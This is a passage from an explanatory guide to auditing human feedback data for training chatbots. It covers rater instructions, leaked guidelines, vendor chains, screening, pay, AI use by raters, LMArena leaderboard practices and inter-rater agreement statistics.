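Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) ran the best-controlled experiment on the effect of layout, reported in *Annotation Sensitivity*. They recruited 917 raters in the United States to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. All raters read the same definitions and examples, but each was randomly assigned to one of five layouts that differed only in how the questions were arranged. Each tweet received three labels in each layout.

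| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

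The single screen, which the team suspects is the most common layout in practice, produced the fewest labels of both kinds. When raters answered one question for a whole batch and then the other question for the same batch, they applied each label less often if its question came second. The team suggests that fatigue lowered the quality of the second round of labels.

Kern and colleagues then trained a separate copy of BERT, an older language model from Google, on each set of labels. They scored the copies by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets. The copy trained on single-screen labels scored 77.2% for offensive language, while the others scored between 79.2% and 80.2%. The gap is modest given that the share of tweets labelled offensive differed by up to 7.4 points between sets.

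The random assignment makes it fairly safe to attribute the different percentages in the table to layout. Changes in the labels of individual tweets are harder to interpret, because the team compared majority labels between layouts but did not run any layout twice. Some of the disagreement would probably have appeared even if the layout had stayed the same. Labelling tweets is also simpler than comparing two long answers, so the size of the effect may be different for that task.

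Examples in instructions can influence people more than layout does when they write text instead of judging it. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets of questions that paid workers had written to test language models. On average, about 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions followed one dominant pattern, such as "How long...", and about 61% of the questions people then wrote followed it too. In Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, questions asking for a name made up 36% of the examples but nearly 60% of the data. The dominant pattern became much less common when the team had people write questions for two of the datasets without seeing any examples, which suggests that it came at least partly from the examples and not just from the task.

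This narrowness affected the models too. When Parmar and colleagues trained smaller models only on questions that followed the pattern, their average score across seven datasets was 55.9 on test questions with the same pattern and 42.2 on the rest. Training on all the questions raised these averages to 56.4 and 52.4. The gaps were smaller for larger models.

The same thing could happen in preference datasets where raters write the prompts. Anthropic's Slack message suggested nonsense questions, such as why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta. An auditor can search HH-RLHF for close variants of the message's examples. If there are many, part of the dataset reflects Anthropic's suggestions more than the questions people would ask on their own.

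Instructions also affect AI feedback. In *AIR* (2025), researchers varied the instructions for a model that judged answers, then trained another model on each set of judgments. Before this training, the second model averaged 34.0 across five tests. Afterwards its average ranged from 40.7, when the judge compared pairs of answers and explained its choices, to 42.7, when the judge scored answers one at a time under basic instructions. More elaborate instructions did not produce better training data here, though a model's reaction to instructions is weak evidence of how people would react.

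Raters who read identical wording may still answer different questions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often form an opinion on the spot or interpret a question in different ways. When they removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A smaller group can produce a different majority by chance, so an auditor would want to know how many verdicts flip when the same number of raters is removed at random.

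### Leaked and public guidelines

Outsiders mostly learn of large developers' current instructions through the press. For example, workers at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company, rated answers from Google's Gemini and could once skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise", such as in coding or mathematics. In December 2024, Google told them to stop skipping such prompts, according to TechCrunch's reporting as summarised in Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*.

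Android Authority quotes the new rule, which told raters to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and to note that they lacked the relevant knowledge. According to Engadget, raters could now skip a prompt only if much of the information was missing or the content was harmful. Google responded that its raters do many kinds of work across its products.

The change matters most for specialist prompts. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives the example of a question about cardiology. Under the old rule, a rater with no scientific background could skip it. Under the new rule, the same rater might judge only whether the answer was clear and polite. That rating may be good enough for teaching a model Google's preferred style, but it is poor evidence of whether the answer was medically accurate. An auditor should ask for the date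 of every label and the raters' notes, then analyse the labels from self-declared non-experts separately. The reports do not show whether Google trained Gemini on these ratings.

Auditors should check leaked documents before relying on them. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) describes a Business Insider investigation that found Scale AI's training materials for several clients in public Google Docs. Outsiders could edit some of the files, so a copy of one of these may differ from what raters saw. An auditor should look for the file's revision history or an earlier saved copy.

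A document's age and purpose can also be in dispute. The magazine Inc. found safety guidelines from Surge AI on subjects such as medical advice and hate speech. According to Futurism, they were last updated in July 2024. Surge AI took them offline after Inc. contacted it in 2025, and a spokesperson said they were several years old and purely for internal research. Raters' dated copies, or screenshots of the task, would help show whether anyone had used the guidelines on a client's project.

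Developers may not know every instruction their raters receive. Anthropic said it had played no part in Surge AI's list of approved and banned websites, according to the Business Insider report quoted in beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*. If so, even a truthful and complete answer from Anthropic would have left out the list. Auditors also need to ask the vendor, and preferably some raters.

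Some leaks reveal a company's policy without showing how raters applied it. In August 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's standards for acceptable chatbot behaviour, a document of more than 200 pages for staff and contractors. The software developer Willison (2025) called such documents some of the best documentation of how AI systems should behave. An auditor could use Meta's standards to judge whether an answer broke company policy, but to judge a preference label, the auditor would also need to know how raters were told to choose between two answers that both followed the policy or both broke it.

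Google is much more open about search, where it publishes the full guidelines for the people who rate its results. These include the rating scale, definitions, many worked examples and a log of changes, so an outsider can try the task. Google has not published equivalent guidelines for Gemini's raters. The search guidelines can't substitute for them, because judging whether a web page meets a searcher's needs is a different task from choosing between two chatbot answers. But the fact that Google publishes them weakens the argument that rater instructions have to be secret.

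Vendors also publish some material. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a template from a company that supplies experts for AI training, has raters rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order. This order resembles OpenAI's priorities for labeling InstructGPT's training data and roughly reverses its priorities for the final evaluation. The template is undated, and it is unclear which projects used it, if any. It requires raters to explain any trade-off they made, which helps auditors check whether they followed the stated order. If most explanations mention accuracy before helpfulness, raters probably did not follow it.

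### Testing two versions of the instructions

An auditor who has both the old and new instructions can measure how much the change affected raters' labels. The auditor can take 500 pairs that raters labelled under the old instructions, recruit new raters from one source and divide them at random into two groups. One group gets the old instructions, the other gets the new ones, and both label all 500 pairs during the same weeks. No rater should see both versions, because raters who have read one may keep applying it.

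The next step is to compare each group's labels with the originals. Suppose 60 labels (12%) flip under the new instructions, and 40 (8%) flip in the group that repeated the old ones. Those 40 flips come from close calls, slips and differences between the original raters and the new ones, all of which affect the other group too. The change in instructions therefore accounts for about 20 of the 60 flips, or 4 percentage points.

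The 4-point difference is uncertain. Suppose 25 pairs flipped in both groups, which leaves 35 that flipped only under the new instructions and 15 only under the old. The standard error of the difference is then about √(35 + 15), or 7 pairs, so a 95% range is roughly 20 plus or minus 14 pairs, or 1 to 7 points. With the same percentages but only 100 pairs, the range would include zero, and the auditor could not tell whether the change in instructions had any effect.

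Counting flips can also miss a real effect. If raters split 50 to 50 on a pair under the old instructions and 60 to 40 in favour of the safer answer under the new ones, an original rater and a new one would disagree half the time whichever instructions the new rater followed. The new instructions would cause no extra flips even though they moved 10 votes in every 100. The auditor should therefore record the direction of each flip. If 45 of the 60 flips went towards the safer answer and 15 went away from it, the net shift is 30 pairs, or 6 points. If the 40 flips in the other group split evenly, ordinary variation is unlikely to explain that shift.

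For a change like Google's skip rule, the test has to count skipped prompts as well. If raters under the old rule skip 50 of the 500 pairs, the auditor can compare flips only on the other 450. The auditor needs to check the 50 skipped pairs separately against expert judgments, because the new rule adds labels from people who would previously have skipped them.

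## Checking who the raters were and how the platform shaped their answers

Two groups of raters can follow the same instructions and still produce different labels if one group knows the subject better, works faster or sees the answers in a different layout. An auditor therefore has to find out who the raters were and how they worked, which usually means asking companies other than the developer.

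### The chain from developer to rater

Some vendors that supply developers with human feedback find their raters through other companies. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva mapped these suppliers for SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 companies for data work, which includes judging chatbot answers but also tasks such as labelling images for self-driving cars. Amazon appears to have 18 suppliers, and Google and Microsoft 15 each.

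Different companies can hold different parts of the records. Microsoft, for example, hosts a platform called the Universal Human Relevance System, and vendors such as Appen and Clickworker connect their own workers to it. Microsoft may therefore have the log of each task, while the vendor knows who did it and what they earned. The table shows where an auditor would normally look first.

| Link in the chain | Records it is likely to have | What it may not know |
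|---|---|---|
| Developer | Prompts, answers, delivered labels, rules for accepting work | Raters' names, pay and failed applicants |
| Vendor | Training material, test scores, removals, rates of pay | Which model the labels went into |
| Subcontractor or crowd platform | Identity checks, location, payments, account history | The purpose of the task |
| Rater | Screenshots, messages, payslips | What other raters saw |

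An outsider can begin as Silva did, with press reports, trade union statements and the vendors' own publications. These leads need checking, because Lambert says some data companies have publicly listed customers they had never worked with. Even a genuine contract doesn't show that a vendor's raters judged answers for a particular model.

AI developers also change suppliers. Appen's workers had helped train the Google model now called Gemini, but in 2024 Google ended the contract and moved the work to new suppliers. In 2025 Google cut ties with Scale AI after Meta announced it would buy 49% of the company. If labels shift after a change like this, the auditor should suspect a platform effect before concluding that individual raters changed their minds.

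Records can also be lost when a vendor closes. Sama, which once worked for Meta and OpenAI, is liquidating its assets, according to a letter to creditors described in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026). An auditor who needs Sama's test scores or payment records should write to the liquidator soon.

### Recruitment

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared ratings from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk with ratings from three English teachers. Both groups scored stories from 1 to 5, with three raters per story. The stories came from 200 prompts, each with one story by a person and one by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model whose stories often went off topic. The Mechanical Turk workers came from English-speaking countries and had good records on the platform.

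| Raters and display | Coherence: human / GPT-2 | Relevance to prompt: human / GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, one story at a time | 3.92 to 4.11 / 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 / 3.44 |
| Mechanical Turk, both stories together | 3.83 / 3.39 | 3.49 / 2.70 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | 4.38 / 3.73 | 3.82 / 2.54 |

The ranges in the first row come from three runs of the same task on different days, each with new workers. On the second day, the human stories scored 3.92 for coherence and GPT-2's scored 3.82. A researcher who ran the task only on that day could have concluded that GPT-2 wrote almost as coherently as people, although the teachers saw a large difference.

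Three teachers are a small sample, and their scores could have reflected personal habits. But Karpinska and colleagues also ran the task with three certified teachers from the freelance platform Upwork, so that researchers who don't know any teachers could repeat the study. They also rated the human stories higher for coherence and relevance. The teachers weren't much more expensive than Mechanical Turk workers. Rating 200 stories cost $144 on Mechanical Turk, $187.50 with the first teachers and $262.50 with the Upwork teachers.

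This fits earlier evidence, cited in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, that Mechanical Turk workers tend to judge a text by its form more than its content. But this may not be true of every crowd. For *BigCodeArena* (2025), volunteers compared programs written by AI models and could run the code before voting. Two experienced programmers then re-judged 470 of these comparisons without seeing the volunteers' votes. They agreed with the volunteers 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (83.2%).

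The Mechanical Turk findings are also a poor guide to the people who now do the best-paid work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. An auditor should compare raters from the actual vendor with raters from a second source on the same items.

That design could also settle whether Scale AI's raters gave stronger scores than Translated's because of the vendor or the prompts, a question NVIDIA's team left open. Both vendors could have raters with good English judge the same 500 English pairs in random order. If Scale AI's raters still chose −2 or +2 much more often, the prompts could not be the reason.

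### Screening

Vendors and developers usually test applicants before hiring them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had applicants rank model answers and flag sensitive content, then compared their choices with its own researchers'. Ouyang and colleagues report a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on both tasks. Applicants also wrote answers to sensitive prompts and said which groups' sensitivities they felt able to recognise.

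A test like this removes careless applicants, but it also removes careful ones who disagree with the researchers. Suppose applicants' rates of agreement with the researchers follow a bell curve with an average of 65% and a standard deviation of 10 points. A cutoff of 75% is one standard deviation above the average, so about 16 applicants in 100 pass, and their average agreement is about 80%. If the developer then reports that its raters agree with its researchers 80% of the time, that doesn't show that people in general would make the same choices, because the developer selected its raters for agreement.

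Some of the 80% is also luck. If the test has 50 pairs, chance moves an applicant's score by about 7 points in either direction, which accounts for nearly half of the variance in the example. The successful applicants would score about 73% on new pairs. An auditor who finds 73% might suspect that standards have slipped since the test, even though the raters have not changed.

Screening doesn't always make raters agree more with each other. OpenAI hired a second group of raters from the same vendors, who didn't take the screening test and produced no training data. This group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters. The auditor can measure the effect of screening in a given project by having some rejected applicants label the same pairs as those who passed. If the two groups choose differently and both give sensible reasons, the test selected raters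 for their point of view.

Crowd platforms offer cheaper filters based on a worker's record, and some of these do very little. Karpinska and colleagues tried four levels of filtering on the human-written stories:

| Workers admitted | Average coherence score | Agreement on coherence (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 3.92 | 0.02 |
| More than 90% of past work approved | 4.07 | 0.06 |
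| Also at least 1,000 approved tasks | 3.85 | 0.08 |
| Also in an English-speaking country | 4.11 | 0.14 |

Agreement was low even with every filter on, and it fell to −0.03 when the team repeated the strictest version on another day. The approval rate is a weak filter because clients rarely reject work. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of workers have a rate of at least 98%, so an auditor learns almost nothing from reading that all raters had "over 90% approval".

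### Pay and time

*Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (Mason and Watts, 2009) reports an experiment on Mechanical Turk in which higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. The payment scheme mattered more. People did better work for less money when paid per completed word puzzle than when paid per word. Judging chatbot answers is a different task, but the result is a good reason to ask exactly what raters were paid for.

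Pay rates vary widely. *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation* (2021) cites earlier estimates that Mechanical Turk workers typically earned $2 to $5 an hour. Recruiters now advertise $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). A project-wide average could hide both extremes.

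Pay is hard to study on its own because it tends to vary with the platform. Anthropic generally paid its HH-RLHF raters per task on Mechanical Turk and per hour on Upwork. If the two groups' labels differed, an auditor couldn't tell whether pay or recruitment caused the difference. A fair test would randomly assign raters from one platform to the two payment schemes.

Hurried work is easier to detect if the recorded times are accurate. Mechanical Turk reports how long each task took, but some workers inflate this time by accepting several tasks at once and leaving them open in separate tabs. Karpinska and colleagues measured the time between submissions instead. Mechanical Turk reported that one worker averaged 360 seconds per story, but the worker's actual average was 22 seconds, with a median of 13. The teachers averaged about 70 seconds for a human-written story.

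The team then removed workers whose median time was under 40 seconds. This deleted 42% of the ratings on average, and between 20% and 72% in individual experiments. On the day with the worst agreement, removing them raised the coherence score of the human stories from 3.92 to 4.33. The hurried workers were often among the most productive, so a few of them could supply much of the data.

A time limit can force even careful raters to skim. At 250 words a minute, two 500-word answers take about four minutes to read, before any fact-checking, so a rater with a two-minute limit could not read both properly. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on data workers in the United States, covers working conditions that include time pressure and unclear performance measures. The auditor should ask for the time limit and any speed targets, since a rater who fears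 losing work may treat a target as a limit.

### Answer order and interface

Raters may favour whichever answer they see first or second, so the usual defence is to put each answer in a random position. If 10,000 raters then choose between two answers with no ties allowed, and position has no effect, the left answer should win about 5,000 times, give or take 100. If it wins 5,300 times, position almost certainly influenced some choices.

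If raters tend to favor the answer on the left and the interface always shows the newer model's answer there, the labels will overstate their preference for the newer model. Random placement spreads this effect evenly between models but doesn't remove it from individual labels. An auditor can't correct for it without a record of where each answer appeared, which HH-RLHF's preference files don't include.

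The order of whole batches can also matter. Karpinska and colleagues had the teachers rate all the human-written stories first and GPT-2's a week later. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, then had to adjust it for the weaker stories. The order may therefore explain some of the gap between the two sets of scores, although the gap in relevance is probably too wide for order to explain all of it.

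Layout had a large effect in the same study. When Mechanical Turk workers saw one story at a time, GPT-2's stories scored almost as well as the human ones. When other workers saw a GPT-2 story and a human one together, GPT-2's relevance score dropped from 3.44 to 2.70. A rater who sees only weak stories may start to score them too generously, and seeing a good story alongside corrects this. Preference pairs build in this comparison, unlike separate scores from 1 to 5.

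Lambert notes that users can think a reasoning model less intelligent if it answers too quickly, and that researchers have not studied such effects well. He also warns that raters who write the prompt and then judge the replies may reward an answer that agrees with them. The auditor should ask whether answers appeared at their natural speed and whether the same person wrote the prompts and judged the replies.

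### Raters who use AI

A rater can paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice, which turns human feedback into AI feedback without the developer's knowledge. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West had 44 Mechanical Turk workers summarise medical abstracts, then checked the summaries for machine-written text and the keystroke logs for signs of pasting. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The study covered one small writing task in ChatGPT's first year, so its figure shouldn't be used as an estimate for raters today.

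Later research suggests that crowd workers' use of language models spread beyond Mechanical Turk. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed people on Prolific, the platform PRISM used. About a third said they had used a language model to help with open-ended survey questions. Raters may be less tempted to do so in preference work, since clicking on the better of two answers takes less effort than writing one, but a click leaves no text to examine for signs of a model's help.

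Survey designers often include attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular option. These can catch a distracted person, but they don't reliably screen out AI systems. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI system that filled in surveys by itself and passed 99.8% of such checks in 6,000 trials. At *RSI Arena* (2026), a public site where visitors vote on pairs of answers, voters passed 161 of 167 attention checks in the second round. That is good evidence that the voters read the questions, but it doesn't rule out that some were AI systems.

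Agreement statistics are no better at revealing AI use. Suppose two human raters agree 65% of the time, and 30% of raters secretly copy the same chatbot's answers, which match people's at the same rate. Two randomly chosen raters will both be copying 9% of the time, and in those cases they will always agree. Overall agreement rises to about 68%, which looks like a slight improvement in quality.

Software that detects AI use can wrongly flag honest raters. If 100 of 1,000 raters use AI, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the others, it flags 80 AI users and 45 honest raters. Removing everyone flagged would mean that more than a third of those removed were honest. A safer approach is to combine several signs, such as pasted text, identical justifications and impossibly short reading times, and then interview the rater or repeat the task under supervision. NVIDIA's written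 justifications give the auditor text to compare.

### Raters' backgrounds

Honest, careful raters from different backgrounds may still disagree. When Karpinska and colleagues admitted only workers from countries where English isn't the main language, the human-written stories scored 3.45 for coherence, compared with 3.92 to 4.11 from workers in English-speaking countries. Knowledge of English is a likely reason, but the two groups may also have used the scale differently.

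Safety questions may have no correct answer to measure raters against. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) shows how much data it takes to study differences between groups of raters. In one part of the dataset, 123 raters in the United States each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. Another part has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from raters in the United States and India. The files keep every rating and link it to the rater's age group, gender and ethnicity. With the three to five raters per item that NVIDIA used, nobody could tell whether a disagreement about a single conversation reflected a difference between groups or between individuals.

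An average can hide such a split completely. Suppose 50 raters from each of two countries judge two conversations:

| Conversation | Country A: unsafe | Country B: unsafe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50% |
| Second | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50% |

Raters disagreed within each country about the first conversation and between countries about the second. If the vendor had recruited 90% of its raters in country A, the second conversation's average would have been 74%, even with the same conversation and instructions.

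Newer evidence suggests that no one group is always stricter. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024), in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, had 630 raters from 30 demographic groups judge about 1,000 AI-generated images. The groups differed in how severe they found the harm, but the differences depended on the type of harm and did not match those that earlier studies had found for text. The crowd's ratings also differed from those of experts trained on safety policies. An auditor therefore can't apply a correction worked out on one dataset to another.

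Published figures about the raters may also come from very few people. Among the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Only 19 raters responded, so 22% is about four people. The survey doesn't show how many labels each rater produced, so readers can't use it to tell whose judgments influenced the model most.

### LMArena and its anonymous voters

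Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, collects votes from the public. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model and publishes a ranking. By June 2026 it had collected 82 million votes, according to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*.

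The site also supplies material for training. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, provides for sharing conversation data with companies that test unreleased models, to help them improve those models. An Arena founder told The Next Web (2026) that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as vendors such as Mercor and Scale AI. However, Arena's voters don't go through a vendor's recruitment and screening.

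Outsiders know very little about the people who vote on Arena. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that Arena's public data gives the time, language and type of task for each vote but no voter identity, so one person may have voted many times. Nobody can use the data to compare voters' backgrounds or to check whether a small group dominates. Deliberate manipulation is another risk. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that about a thousand dishonest votes could change the ranking in simulations. Arena knew of no real attempts at the time, and it worked with the researchers on stronger defences.

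The best-known audit of the site found a problem with the models' owners rather than the voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined public and privately collected data on 2 million comparisons and found that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model in private and publish the score of only one. Meta had tested 27 versions before Llama 4's release. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

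Picking the best of several scores inflates the result because every score includes some luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap. LMArena is right that the gap is unremarkable, since each score had a margin of about 20 points and the difference had a margin of about 30. But a company that could choose which copy to publish would still have gained 17 points by chance.

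How much companies gained in practice is less clear. Singh and colleagues, who ran a simulation, report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes arrive. The gain depends on how widely the versions' scores vary. The best of 50 scores is typically about 2.2 standard deviations above their average, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard deviation of only 5, roughly what luck alone might produce. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions implies a standard deviation of about 27. If the versions really differ that much in quality, part of the gain comes from choosing a better model, as LMArena argues, and part still comes from luck.

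The audit also found unequal access to the feedback. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 models with public weights received 29.7% between them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on the Arena Hard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that an AI judge scores that test, so the result doesn't prove a similar gain with human voters.

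Some of the changes LMArena promised appear in its 2026 policy. If a company tested a model anonymously, the model's score is now marked "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release. The site also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that the site had quietly stopped showing, while its official list had 47. Companies can still test several versions in private and withdraw them, and Arena releases only a fraction of its data. Outsiders can recalculate scores from the released votes, but they still can't tell how many private tests came before a model's release.

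### Logs to request

An auditor should ask for raw logs as well as totals, because totals can be impossible to reconcile. *SlopBench* (2026), a test of repetitive AI writing, has a voting site that counted 1,587 accepted votes. Each vote involves two models, so the models' individual records should have totaled 3,174 appearances, but they totaled 2,914. The site has other models and a limit on votes per visitor, either of which could explain the missing 260, but the raw log is unpublished and the researchers could not check.

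The request should also include deleted votes. RSI Arena's first round, held partly at an AI conference, collected 1,685 votes in ordinary comparisons and kept 1,291 after checks that included whether the voter had had time to read both answers. With the other 394, an auditor could test whether the ranking depends on the minimum reading time the organisers chose.

| Log | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
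| Vendor, subcontractor and platform for each label, with dates | A change of supplier that looks like rater drift |
| Every applicant's test score, with the pass mark | Agreement that comes partly from selection |
| Random rater identifiers and the number of labels from each | A few people producing most of the data |
| Opening and submission times for all of a rater's tasks | Rushed work behind inflated working times |
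| Payment rules, speed targets and rejected work | Pressure to hurry or to guess the expected answer |
| Position of each answer and version of the interface | Preferences for a position or a layout |
| Pasted text and written justifications | Possible use of AI |
| Raters' countries, languages and survey answers | Disagreements that an average hides |
| Deleted labels, with the reason for each deletion | A filter that decides the result |
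| All private model tests, including withdrawn ones | Scores picked from several attempts |

Some of these logs intrude on raters' privacy. Scale AI has been accused of spying on the people who train AI through it, as Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026) reports. Auditors rarely need recordings of a rater's screen, because times, positions and a note that pasting occurred are enough for most of the checks above.

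## Measuring agreement between raters and drift over time

With the labels and logs, an auditor can calculate how often raters agreed with each other, how often they repeated their own earlier choices, and whether either figure changed during the project. The arithmetic is simple, but comparing published figures can be misleading because they often measure different things.

### Three measures of agreement

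Percentage agreement is the share of items that two raters labeled the same way. If they judge 100 preference pairs and choose the same answer in 73, their agreement is 73%. They would agree on about 50 if both chose at random, so 73% overstates how well they did.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement that chance would produce and divides by the most that raters could improve on chance:

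kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When raters choose between two options and pick each half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5. Agreement of 73% gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.46. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Chance agreement rises when one label dominates. If two raters each call 80% of answers safe, they will agree on 68% by chance, so agreement of 80% gives a kappa of only 0.375. *Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering* (2020) illustrates the problem with the same two figures. *PairPref* (2026) has an extreme case, in which one rater accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but their kappa was 0. Preference pairs mostly avoid this problem if the developer randomizes the order of the answers,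 because each position then wins about half the time. The problem remains for safety labels if nearly every answer is safe.

For labels on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which treats large disagreements as worse than small ones. Under quadratic weighting, gaps of one, two and six points count as 1, 4 and 36. The choice of weights can greatly change the result. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven items on a four-point scale and never differed by more than one point. Their kappa was 0.53 without weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights.

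Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is the average gap between scores for the same item, and chance disagreement is the average gap between scores drawn at random from the whole dataset. For a balanced two-way choice, alpha is 1 − 0.27/0.5, or 0.46, almost the same as kappa. Alpha has the advantage of working with any number of raters and with items that some raters skipped, which is normal in crowd work. By convention, an alpha of 0.80 is good and anything below 0.67 is too low to support firm conclusions.

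Alpha can also be negative. Jafari and colleagues report −0.203 for one of the factors their three psychiatrists scored, how clearly the chatbot stated its limits. They take this to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low, but a fixed difference in strictness can also make alpha negative. Suppose one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2. If alpha is calculated from squared differences, the difference is always 4 for scores of the same answer and averages 2 for scores drawn at random. Alpha is then 1 − 4/2, or −1, even though neither rater ranked any answer above another. The psychiatrists came close to this pattern, since one of them gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers while another used 3, 4 and 5. A rater who takes two points off every answer would still make the same choices between pairs, so low agreement on scores doesn't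 always mean low agreement on preferences.

### Published figures for preference data

The table lists agreement figures from older and newer projects. The last row comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people compared two chatbot answers to their own questions, one written with access to personal details about the person asking.

| Project | Year | People compared | Result |
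|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's work on summaries | 2020 | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | Screened raters with each other | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | Unscreened raters with each other | 77.3% |
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | Anthropic's researchers with its raters | About 63% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | Raters with each other, after filtering | Weighted kappa 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | Raters with each other, after filtering | Weighted kappa 0.890 |
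| BigCodeArena | 2025 | Two programmers with each other | 83.2% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 2026 | Raters with their own choices three days earlier | 68.0% |

Agreement is higher when one answer is plainly better, and the tasks range from judging summaries to running programs, so these figures don't rank the raters by how careful they were. If each rater independently sides with the majority view 84% of the time, two raters will agree on 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%, of pairs. Agreement of 73% can therefore mean that 16% of the labels depart from the majority view, not that 27% are wrong.

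NVIDIA's two figures are much higher than the 0.46 that corresponds to 73% agreement, but they can't be compared with it directly. Wang and colleagues used quadratic weights and calculated kappa after their filter had kept only the three closest scores for each pair and discarded pairs with large disagreements.

A filter like this can produce perfect agreement from random scores. Suppose raters ignored the answers and tossed coins to choose between −2 and +2. With five raters, at least three scores would always match, so the three closest would be identical. With three or four raters, the filter would discard every pair that lacked three matching scores. The remaining labels would have a kappa of 1.

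NVIDIA's labels contain real signal, since a reward model trained on them picked the better answer 82.4% of the time on RM-Bench, a separate test. But the kappa of 0.890 doesn't establish this. An auditor should ask for agreement on the labels as the vendors delivered them, before any filtering.

### Slips, disagreements and unstable answers

Raters may disagree because one clicked the wrong button, because they want different things from a chatbot, or because one has no settled view and might answer differently on another day. Measuring agreement between raters can't distinguish these cases, so the auditor also needs to measure each rater's consistency by showing them the same items again.

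*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has one of the few published figures for how consistently raters judge the same preference pairs over time. Ten raters returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 pairs, or 68%.

A 20% rate of random flips would produce that result. If a rater records the opposite of their real preference one time in five, two judgments match when both are right or both are flipped, which happens 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the time. The estimate is rough because, with 75 pairs, the 95% range for self-consistency is about 57% to 79%. Raters could also switch to "about the same" the second time, which broke the match without reversing the preference.

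Random flips pull recorded preferences towards an even split. Suppose 80% of people truly prefer answer A, and every rater has a 20% chance of recording the wrong choice:

0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68

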